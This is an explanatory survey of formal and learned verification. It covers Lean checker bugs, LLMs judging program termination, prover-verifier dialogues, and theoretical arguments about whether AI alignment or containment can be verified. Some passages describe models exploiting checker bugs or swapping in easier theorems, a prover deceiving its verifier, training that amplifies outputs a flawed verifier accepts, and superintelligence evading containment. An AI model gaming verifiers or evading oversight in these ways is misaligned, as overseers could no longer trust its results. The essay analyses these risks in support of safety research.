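The software around the kernel needs protection too. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes how, before version 4.20.0, Lean's apply? command could report success without producing a proof that the kernel had checked. Another command, native_decide, proves a statement by running compiled code, so anyone who accepts its proofs must trust the entire compiler as well as the kernel. Known compiler bugs have led to proofs of "False". The paper recommends the strictest available checks wherever a proof earns a training reward. Rare bugs matter more in such training because the model may find ones that people would hardly ever trigger by accident.

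A checker must also confirm that the proof proves the right statement. In a Zulip Chat Archive discussion (2025), Jason Rute proposed comparing each submitted proof with a reference version of the theorem written by someone else, so that an untrusted model supplies only the proof. This prevents the model from replacing the theorem with an easier one.

Checker bugs are easier to repair than a model's errors. A model's false verdict usually leaves nothing to recheck, but a corrected kernel can recheck saved certificates and will reject any that depended on the bug.

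## How reliable are language models when they give the verdict themselves?

The verification loop in the previous section returns "yes" or "no" only after a checker has accepted a certificate. A developer can also skip the checker and ask a model directly, perhaps because no conventional tool supports the programming language or because nobody has found a certificate. Without a checker, the only way to learn how reliable the model is is to measure it. The most detailed measurements concern termination.

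### 2,328 programs and five models

Sultan and colleagues used the termination category of the 2025 software verification competition (SV-COMP), which contains 2,328 valid C programs. The programs average about 6,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read, and the longest has almost 97,000. About 66 per cent stop on every input, and the others run forever on at least one.

Four of the five models reason at length before they answer: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the openly available CWM and Qwen3-32B. The fifth, GPT-4o, is an older model that answers directly. All five received the same prompt, with no tuning for the task, and answered 20 times for each program. The description of an endless run that had to accompany "does not terminate", called a witness, was a graph of program states containing a cycle, and a conventional verifier, UAutomizer, tested whether the program could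 really follow that cycle. The competition's rules set the points:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "terminates" | +2 |
| Correct "does not terminate", witness confirmed | +1 |
| Correct "does not terminate", witness not confirmed | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrong "does not terminate" | −16 |
| Wrong "terminates" | −32 |

Answering "terminates" gains points on average only if the model is right more than 94 per cent of the time (32/34). The threshold for "does not terminate" is the same (16/17) if the witness always passes. It rises to 97.5 per cent if only 41 per cent of witnesses pass, the best rate any model achieved.

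The total also gives equal weight to four groups of programs, although one group has 34 programs and another more than 1,800. A single wrong "terminates" in the smallest group therefore lowers the total by about 550 points, out of a maximum of 4,079. In the results from SV-COMP (2026), Graves-CPA, which chooses among existing verification tools, earned more than 1,600 points before weighting in two of the groups and none in a third. It lost 115 points in the smallest group, which left it with a weighted total of −994.

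### Disagreement as a reason to abstain

The models rarely abstained, although they were told in the prompt that wrong answers lose points and were advised to abstain when unsure. GPT-5 answered "unknown" 0.5 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 0.3 per cent of the time. Sultan and colleagues therefore added a consensus vote. They drew ten of the 20 answers at random, ignored any "unknown", and returned a verdict if the rest agreed or "unknown" if they didn't.

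The table compares single answers, the vote, and the three best conventional tools of 2025. It gives separate F1 scores for terminating and non-terminating programs. Each score combines the share of a model's verdicts of that kind that are correct with the share of programs of that kind that it identifies, and a perfect score is 1. An answer of "unknown" counts as an error.

| Verifier | Score, one answer | Score, vote | F1, one answer | F1, vote | "Unknown" after vote |
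|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 3,685 | – | – | – | – |
| UAutomizer | 3,334 | – | – | – | – |
| AProVE | 2,219 | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 8% |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 0.91 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.63 | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 0.90 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.59 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 0.73 / 0.49 | 0.73 / 0.50 | 30% |

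With the vote, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third in the competition. GPT-4o's single answers scored far below 0, which is the score of a verifier that always returns "unknown". Among the reasoning models, Qwen3-32B gained the most from the vote. The vote removed many of its right answers, which lowered its F1, but it also removed enough wrong ones to raise its score from 225 to 2,895.

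Voting helps only if a model's errors vary from one answer to the next. If a model gives the wrong verdict on a program with probability q each time, independently, all ten answers are wrong with probability q¹⁰, which is about one in a thousand for q = 0.5 but 60 per cent for q = 0.95. Voting therefore lets the verifier abstain but doesn't make it sound, because the model can make the same mistake in all ten answers. Voting also discards correct verdicts. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time on a program, all ten answers are right only 35 per cent of the time.

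### Right verdicts without valid evidence

Even when GPT-5 correctly answered "does not terminate", only 41.4 per cent of its witnesses passed the validator's check. The rate was 40.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 25 and 31 per cent for the other three models. Most of the failed witnesses were well-formed graphs describing a run that the validator rejected, although about a quarter of CWM's outputs had formatting errors.

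GPT-5 supplied a confirmed witness for 40.7 per cent of the non-terminating programs, or about 14 per cent of all the programs. For the other 86 per cent, a user has the verdict but no machine-checked evidence for it.

The witness format is complicated, so Sultan and colleagues also asked for a simpler answer, a condition on the inputs that makes the program run forever. In one of their examples, a loop runs while y > 0. If x is negative, each round sets y to −x − 1, and otherwise it lowers y by 1. The loop runs forever exactly when x < −1 and y > 0, because y then stays positive. They call a condition sound if every input that meets it leads to an endless run, and complete if it covers every such input. They used the SMT solver Z3 to compare a model's condition with the right one by searching for an input that satisfies only one of them. Their test would mark "x = −5 and y > 0" wrong because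 it is sound but incomplete.

On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right condition 87 per cent of the time and a valid graph 80 per cent of the time. On 40 others involving products or squares, it gave the right condition 77 per cent of the time. The format therefore seems to account for only a small part of the failures on the full set, where the programs are longer and harder.

All five models scored lower on longer programs. The programs that GPT-5 wrongly judged to terminate averaged 13,500 tokens, against 4,400 for those it rightly judged to terminate. Sultan and colleagues call this only an association, since long programs also tend to have more variables and more complicated control flow. GPT-5 also failed on 15 per cent of the programs with several threads, mostly by reporting endless runs that do not exist, but on almost none of those that test ordinary loops, arrays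 or recursion.

### What the termination results leave untested

The competition's programs and their correct verdicts are public, so a model might have seen them in training. Sultan and colleagues think memorization is unlikely to explain the results, because models also handled the new format for conditions. On a separate set of Python programs, renaming functions and variables did not lower the scores. Rewriting the C programs without changing what they do, or writing new ones designed to mislead a model, would be a more direct test. Sultan and colleagues left both to later work, and say their findings describe how models behave on programs of this kind but are not definitive evidence that models can reason about programs in general.

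*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) asked models whether two programs give the same output on every input, and found that simple rewrites of one program could change their verdicts. The benchmark tested models such as GPT-4o, so current models may be more robust. In hardware design, *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) reports that a model trained to predict whether two circuit descriptions are equivalent was right 68.1 per cent of the time. Designers can use such a predictor to decide which pairs to examine first, but they still need a formal equivalence check.

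Newer models do better on a related task. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models check equational proofs, in which each step replaces an expression with an equal one. Gemini 3.1 correctly judged whether a proof was valid 98 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Only 13 models reached 70 per cent, and the weakest did no better than guessing. Even the best models were worse at explaining why a proof was correct than at recognising that it was. Many middling models, such as o4-mini, did far worse still when they had to diagnose the error in a flawed proof.

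The comparison with conventional tools is also uncertain. The models made ten or more attempts per program on remote servers, while each tool had 15 minutes of processor time. The competition accepts a witness if any of several validators confirms it, whereas Sultan and colleagues used only one, so they probably understate the models' scores. The tools' ranking also changes from year to year. PROTON scored 90 per cent of the maximum in both 2025 and 2026 (3,368 out of 3,734 in 2026), but UAutomizer fell from 82 to 70 per cent on a somewhat different set of programs. GPT-5 with voting scored 86 per cent of the 2025 maximum.

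A tool can score highly in this category without proving its "terminates" verdicts. According to Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, the competition now has a format for termination witnesses, but very few validators support it. In 2026, validators therefore analysed these witnesses without affecting the scores, so a correct "terminates" earned its two points without confirmed evidence. PROTON looks for loops that return to an earlier state, which soundly establishes non-termination. If it finds none, it relies on what Sultan and colleagues call high-confidence termination checks, a weaker claim than proof.

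### What acceptance is worth depends on the generator

When a verifier filters programs written by another model, its error rates alone do not determine what share of the accepted programs are correct. Suppose it accepts 95 per cent of correct programs and 5 per cent of wrong ones.

- If the generator is right 60 per cent of the time, 1,000 programs include 600 correct ones, of which 570 pass, and 400 wrong ones, of which 20 pass. About 97 per cent of the accepted programs (570 of 590) are correct.
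- If the generator is right 1 per cent of the time, 10,000 programs include 100 correct ones, of which 95 pass, and 9,900 wrong ones, of which 495 pass. Only 16 per cent of the accepted programs (95 of 590) are correct.

If a verifier accepts 95 per cent of correct programs and 5 per cent of wrong ones, the share of accepted programs that are correct still depends on the generator. When 60 per cent of the generator's programs are correct, about 97 per cent of the accepted ones are correct. When only 1 per cent are correct, that share is about 16 per cent. For 99 per cent of the weaker generator's accepted programs to be correct, the verifier could accept no more than about one wrong program in 10,000. Users usually need a verifier most on hard problems, where the generator is seldom right and an accepted program is therefore least likely to be correct.

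The same arithmetic applies to a verifier that looks for faults. About a third of the competition's programs fail to terminate. In a code base where only one in a hundred fails to terminate, a verifier with these error rates would be wrong in 84 per cent of its reports of non-termination, even if it had done well on the benchmark.

The 5 per cent figure may be too low for a particular generator, since it is an average over the wrong programs the developer tested. If the verifier is also a language model, it may accept the same kinds of mistake that the generator makes. For this reason, Yin (2026) argues in *Grading the Graders* that another language model's verdict is not independent evidence.

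### Making one model defend its answer to another

A verifier can ask questions before it decides, as in the interactive proofs described earlier. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tried this in *Trust but Verify*, using language models with no special training. One model, the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five small claims. A second model, the verifier, accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim. If challenged, the prover must justify that claim and may change its answer. The exchange lasts at most 12 verifier turns. The system reports an answer with confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

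In the classical protocols, random choices and exact arithmetic bound the chance that a false claim is accepted. A language model's verdict has neither protection, so Sedoc and colleagues measured how often accepted answers were right. They used GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder and covers many academic fields. The questions are not about programs, but the same method would apply to verdicts about programs.

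The first GPQA row gives results for the simpler alternative of asking one model eight times and accepting only unanimous answers. All figures are percentages. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

| Prover and verifier | Right among accepted | Right among the rest | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPQA Diamond** | | | | |
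| Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight answers agree | 92 | 63 | 79 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 84 | 52 | 84 | 52 |
| The same pair, at least one challenge | 90 | 61 | 73 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 98 | 63 | 54 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | 97 | 91 | 58 | 27 |
| **Humanity's Last Exam** | | | | |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59 | 31 | 68 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 37 | 69 | 65 |
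| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 22 | 23 | 33 |

On GPQA, accepted answers were right more often than the rest for every pair. But Haiku 4.5 accepted about half of the wrong answers, so its acceptance multiplied the odds of a right answer by only 1.6. GPT-5.4-mini was stricter. Its acceptance multiplied the odds by about 12, but it rejected almost half of the right answers. Requiring at least one challenge made Haiku stricter too, and brought its results close to those of the vote. The dialogue took about six model calls per question with this requirement and three without it, compared with eight for the vote.

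The vote and the dialogue catch partly different errors, so combining them gives more reliable answers, but to fewer questions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 107 of the 198 questions passed both, and 96 per cent of those answers were right. The dialogue rejected eight of the 12 wrong answers on which the vote was unanimous.

Sedoc and colleagues judge a pairing by the gap between the first two columns, which is 32 points for Sonnet and Haiku on GPQA. The gap is only 7 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, which they attribute to a lenient verifier. But the small gap is partly due to the prover's accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong on only 11 questions, so most of the answers Flash-Lite rejected had to be correct.

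On Humanity's Last Exam, the gap in accuracy between accepted answers and the others shrank to 4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. For Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 it reversed, and accepted answers were right less often than the others. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku could object only on subjects it knew something about, and accepted arguments it could not assess. The strongest pair kept a gap of 28 points overall and 49 points in mathematics, but its gap in engineering was −24 points, on only 25 questions.

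A verifier can therefore be useful on one set of questions and harmful on a harder one. Calculating the gap requires knowing which answers are right, although Sedoc and colleagues describe a closing gap as a warning that requires no answer key. A user without an answer key would have to test the prover and verifier on similar questions with known answers. The experiments also assume that the prover defends the answer it judges best, and a prover that tried to deceive the verifier could do better than these figures suggest.

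### Selecting and training against the verifier

Sedoc and colleagues propose restarting the dialogue until the verifier accepts, but warn that this would make acceptance look more reliable than it is. The verifier with 5 per cent error rates shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a generator always solves 60 per cent of the problems and always fails on the rest, it writes a new program after each rejection, and the verifier's errors on successive programs are independent.

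| Attempts allowed per problem | Problems with an accepted program | Correct among the accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 97% |
| 10 | 76% | 79% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 60% |

With 100 attempts, almost every problem gets an accepted program, but the verifier does not improve on the generator's own 60 per cent. Retrying helped in the earlier example of a 20-step argument because that verifier never accepted a faulty step.

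Choosing the highest-scoring of many programs has a similar effect. Suppose that one in every thousand programs a model writes is wrong but gets a higher score from the verifier than any correct program. The highest-scoring program will be one of these 1 per cent of the time when the model writes ten programs, about 63 per cent of the time when it writes 1,000, and almost always when it writes 10,000. A larger search makes the result worse, even though the verifier ranks nearly all programs correctly.

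Balcan and colleagues say learned verifiers can be used to select complete solutions, guide a search through partial solutions, and train the generator. Training makes accepted outputs more common, including wrong ones. Suppose that in each round a model writes many programs, a verifier accepts some of them, and training makes the model reproduce the accepted ones in proportion to how often they occurred. The verifier accepts any correct program with probability 95 per cent and always accepts one kind of wrong program. At first the model writes a million correct programs for every wrong one of that kind.

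Each round multiplies the ratio of the wrong kind to correct programs by 1/0.95, or about 1.05, so after about 270 rounds the two are equally common. A developer who tested the verifier on 100,000 of the model's early programs would probably not have seen the fault. This can happen without any intention to deceive on the model's part, since the training rule alone favours whatever the verifier accepts most reliably.

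If the verifier accepts a program only with a certificate that a sound checker has validated, programs that violate the specification never pass and this growth cannot start. A weak specification can still reward the wrong program, as it did in the cowbell task. With a learned verifier, the developer has to measure its error rates again on the generator's outputs after training, and again after any further training against the same verifier, because that training changes the outputs.

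## What do these limits imply for verifying AI systems?

An AI system is a program, so a verifier can try to prove that it meets its specification on every input, just as it would for a sorting routine. The specification might be that the system never harms anyone, or that it is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend. Several researchers argue from computability theory that no verifier can establish this. Others reply that the theorems concern arbitrary programs, and that engineers can build AI systems whose safety they can prove.

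### Containment and the halting problem

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy was an early advocate of the pessimistic view. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) credits him with introducing the term "unverifiability" in 2017 for the broad claim that nobody can fully verify proofs, software or the behaviour of intelligent agents. He also described a regress in which every verifier needs another verifier to check it.

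Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, turned part of this view into a theorem. A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. They call it containable if some control strategy stops it whenever its program, run on the current state of the world, would harm people, and lets it run otherwise. Such a strategy has to decide whether a given program on a given input does harm. To show that no algorithm can, they use a program like this:

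```
program haltharm, with inputs T and I
    run T on I
    harm humans
```

The proof assumes that running T does no harm in itself, because T has no access to the outside world. Then haltharm does harm exactly when T halts on I, so a decider for harm would also decide the halting problem. The construction is the same as for the squaring program earlier, except for the last line.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to a superintelligence by assuming that it can simulate any Turing machine and that its language contains an instruction that harms humans. They think restricting the class of programs would not help, because a machine meant to solve problems such as epidemics or climate change needs a general-purpose language and must take the state of the world as input.

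The theorem applies even to a verifier that only has to check one fixed program, because no algorithm can determine, for every input, whether haltharm does harm. Harm is undecidable for haltharm because a harmful action depends on the outcome of an arbitrary computation, not merely because the program can simulate any Turing machine. If we change its last line to "print 'done'", the program can still simulate every T, but anyone who reads it can see that it is harmless. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, argue from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways. Such a system can still have safety properties that are easy to prove, as the harmless version of haltharm shows.

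The definition of containment also requires the strategy to let every harmless run proceed. A strategy that blocks every program containing the harmful instruction never misses harm, but it also blocks haltharm when T runs forever and no harm would occur. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that the best we can hope for is a small but positive error rate, though their theorem allows all of those errors to be false alarms.

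A strategy could also let haltharm run and intervene when it reaches its last line. This would make no errors on this program, but it requires recognising a harmful action before it takes effect. That is easy when the action is an instruction labelled "harm humans" and much harder in the real world.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of prediction with the five-state Busy Beaver problem. When they wrote, it was still unknown whether about 40 of the machines ever halt. A 2024 proof has since settled those cases, but the machines are far simpler than any AI system.

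### The trilemma of soundness, completeness and tractability

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no verifier of alignment can be sound, complete and tractable, where tractable means that its running time is polynomial in the size of the system. She gives a method for each pair of properties:

| Properties kept | Example | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Exact solvers for neural networks | Speed, since the worst case takes exponential time |
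| Sound and tractable | Tracking ranges of values through the network | Certificates for some systems that deserve one |
| Complete and tractable | Answering "aligned" every time | Any assurance that the answer is right |

Her last group includes benchmark scores and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. These methods are complete only relative to the score, because an aligned system can also do badly on a benchmark.

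One of the two theorems that make up the trilemma states that a sound and complete verifier cannot be tractable. For networks without feedback, this follows from the hardness of neural-network verification if P ≠ NP. For systems that can simulate any Turing machine, it follows from Rice's theorem. Agarwal grants that deployed language models are not Turing-complete, because they have a fixed context length and finite precision. Only the hardness result applies to them, and it concerns the worst case.

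She also proves that a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete. A verifier can try only finitely many inputs in polynomial time. A misaligned system might behave like an aligned one on all of them and differently elsewhere, and a verifier that cannot tell the two apart must reject both to remain sound.

This proof assumes that the verifier learns about the system only by querying it, although Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself. In her example, a system has one parameter θ between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 for inputs above θ and 0 otherwise, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. She points out that queries outside the range 0.04 to 0.06 cannot distinguish a system with θ = 0.04 from one with θ = 0.06. But a verifier that can read θ can check directly whether it is at most 0.05.

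Even a verifier restricted to queries can try the input 0.05. If the output is 1, then θ is below 0.05 and the system is aligned. If the output is 0, then θ is at least 0.05, so the verifier rejects only one aligned system, the one with θ exactly 0.05. Agarwal also proves that a verifier with n queries must miss a range of aligned systems at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. In her proof, she sets the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems after the verifier has chosen its queries, but a verifier normally knows its specification in advance.

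Agarwal claims that the two theorems are independent, so the limit on queries would remain even if P = NP. But that limit applies only to verifiers that cannot read the weights. If P = NP, a verifier that reads them could be sound and complete for every linear specification of a ReLU network and still run in polynomial time.

The query theorem applies to outside auditors who can only send inputs to a model, and to any evaluation that consists of tests. Agarwal cites OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. She accepts the figure as accurate for the prompts OpenAI tested, but it does not bound the model's behaviour on other prompts.

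Agarwal also trained a network with 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square of inputs. A sound method that tracks ranges certified regions covering up to 49 per cent of the square and returned no certificate for regions covering 64 per cent or more. She presents this as confirmation of the trilemma, but the network was right on only 95 per cent of a grid of test points, so it may not meet the specification on the whole square. An exact check would also be easy, because the 32 units divide the plane along 32 lines into at most 529 regions, and the network is linear on each.

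### Complex instances

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that some safe behaviour is too complex to certify, however much computing power the verifier has. Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Hasan encodes one interaction with an AI system as a string x containing the input, the output and a formal policy. The verifier is a sound formal theory T, which certifies x by proving that the output complies with the policy.

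Hasan assumes that compliant strings are common enough for some of them to have very high complexity. The theorem states that, for all sufficiently large n, T proves no statement of the form "x complies and has complexity above n". Otherwise, a program could search the proofs in T for such a statement and print its x. The program would contain only the search procedure, T's axioms and the number n. If n is a million, writing n takes about 20 bits, and the rest might take 10,000. The program would then be a description of x about 10,000 bits long, contradicting T's proof that x has no description of a million bits or fewer.

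Hasan then concludes that T cannot certify every compliant string of high complexity, but gives no proof of this step, and the conclusion does not follow. Suppose the policy is that a car's commanded speed never exceeds 50 km/h, the input is a gigabyte of camera footage, and the output is 40. The footage may be extremely complex, but proving compliance only requires showing that 40 is at most 50. T cannot, however, prove that the footage has no short description. Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that formal theories have this limitation, and his argument does not depend on any policy.

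If an algorithm can test whether a given output complies, any theory with basic arithmetic can prove every true case by recording the steps of the test. Hasan's theorem does not describe any particular AI system, since the threshold depends only on T and how the interactions are encoded.

Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output. This is a sensible design, but it would not avoid the limit if the limit existed. The checker accepts only proofs in its own theory, T, so a compliant output would have no proof to attach if T could not prove that it complies.

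### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can carry out any computation and modify itself without restriction. His thesis, which he calls the Expressivity Invariant, is that any system expressive enough to be an AGI is too expressive for an algorithm to certify as safe, and that each attempt to avoid this problem reproduces it in another form.

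One such attempt is to consider only finite computers. Gumbau Mezquita replies with Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. First-order logic is a standard formal language for describing objects and their relations. The proof turns each Turing machine into a statement that is true in some finite structure exactly when the machine halts, because a finite structure can record the entire halting run.

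It follows that no algorithm can decide, for every safety property, whether the property holds on all finite hardware configurations. Gumbau Mezquita says that checking a property on one given configuration is decidable, though it may be intractable. Like Rice's theorem, Trakhtenbrot's theorem leaves open whether a particular property has a proof. A proof about an AI system could cover every memory size at once, as the remainder argument for the four-line program covers every n.

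Gumbau Mezquita's result about self-modification concerns a fixed rule that turns each program into its next version. He assumes that the rule depends only on how the program behaves, that it turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that a program that never returns anything is unsafe, as is its next version. Under these assumptions, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next version has the same safety status as the current one. He infers that a certificate can last only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing.

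That inference fails in a simple example. Suppose a program is safe if it always returns a number and never returns 700, and each modification adds 1 to every output. This rule meets all the conditions, because it turns the safe program that always returns 699 into one that always returns 700. If the starting program always returns 1,000, its successors return 1,001, 1,002 and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet one line of arithmetic proves that every version is safe. The theorem rules out an algorithm that works for every starting program, but a developer has only one starting program to verify. Gumbau Mezquita notes that the theorem may not apply if the system can choose only from a small, fixed set of modifications, although this would reduce its capacity for self-improvement.

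He also considers having a second AGI supervise the first. In his view, a supervisor that can fully audit an AGI must be an AGI too, so a chain of supervisors always ends with one that nobody has certified. A weaker supervisor would miss violations outside its view. But his proof for weaker supervisors assumes that they look at the system's behaviour on a fixed set of inputs, and his argument that a system can evade every bounded testing scheme relies on a similar assumption. A proof checker, by contrast, can confirm a claim about infinitely many inputs without running the program on any of them. It is also much simpler than the programs it checks and does not modify itself, so the top of the chain could be a small kernel that people can inspect and repair.

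### Designing the system around the proof

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that engineers study particular programs and can write them to be easy to verify. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. The response also argues that even an AI that surpassed people at every task they routinely face would not need to run arbitrary subroutines. But coding agents such as Claude Code now write and run new programs. Developers can still limit what those programs can affect.

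Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary AI systems. They propose building systems from a few components with proven properties, combined only in ways that preserve those properties. This gives an infinite family of systems that need no further verification. For example, a network layer takes a fixed amount of computation, so any finite stack of layers does too and always halts.

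They also describe a system that is safe whatever its weights are. Suppose M is a model that always halts, and J is a program that judges whether an output o is acceptable for an input i.

```
program filtered, with input i
    o := the output of M on i
    if J approves o for i:   return o
    otherwise:               return a fallback output that J approves for i
```

Every output has J's approval, so nobody has to verify M. The design takes extra computation, gives a less useful answer whenever it uses the fallback, and needs an acceptable fallback for every input. A chatbot can decline to answer, but a car at speed may have no single action that is safe on every road.

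*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. Others can check this proof, just as they can check the program certificates discussed earlier. Language models have become much better at writing programs with certificates, which makes the approach more practical for conventional software.

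### A specification for the open world

A proof of this kind applies to the real world only to the extent that its world model is accurate. A car travelling at 20 metres per second can stop in about 30 metres if the friction coefficient is 0.7, which is typical of a dry road. On ice, with a coefficient of 0.1, it needs about 200 metres. A proof that the car never hits an obstacle more than 30 metres ahead would be valid in a model that assumes a dry road, but the car could still hit one on ice.

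Engineers can add a missing physical condition, such as ice, to a world model. It is much less clear how to formally specify "never harms anyone" for a system that gives medical advice, writes software and talks to millions of people. The specification would have to define harm, and the world model would have to predict how people respond. Yin argues that a verifier can be complete only for properties that someone can state formally. For open-world questions such as medical diagnosis, it can at best compare the proposed answers with independent evidence, and it cannot establish that nothing is missing.

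Melo and colleagues assume that J already exists and acknowledge that defining it is the main difficulty in practice. Agarwal makes the related point that when a system is verified on a limited set of inputs, guaranteeing that the set matches the inputs it will receive in use is harder than the proof itself.

Large trained networks also lack the programmer's reasoning that often makes written programs provable. Training selects weights because they do well on examples, so no one has an explanation of why the network works that could be turned into a proof. The filter avoids this problem for M but depends entirely on J. If J is a trained classifier because nobody can write the rule down, its approval is a learned verdict with the weaknesses described in the previous section.

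### Where the two sides disagree

The two sides mostly agree about the theorems. Alfonseca and colleagues state that undecidability does not prevent us from predicting what particular programs will do, and CSER accepts that no procedure works for all programs. They disagree about whether a verifiable system would be capable enough to be worth building. Alfonseca and colleagues think that a system restricted enough to verify could not solve the hardest problems, while CSER thinks that those problems are not arbitrary and do not require arbitrary programs. A theorem can't settle this, because the answer depends on how many useful actions a sound verifier would block, which developers can measure for a given system and specification.

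They also differ on how much assurance is enough. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are rightly confident that a phone app won't launch a missile. They doubt that this confidence carries over to a superintelligence, which could adapt in ways its designers did not foresee, and they treat anything short of zero risk as a failure of containment. CSER agrees that complex AI systems may have unintended consequences and calls this a great potential source of risk, but sees it as a practical problem and thinks research can reduce the risk.

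Engineers may be able to prove that a system meets a partial specification, such as one that allows it to send data only to approved addresses, and this would close one route to harm. The proof would not cover routes that nobody has thought to specify, and whether the system is safe enough to release depends on those too.
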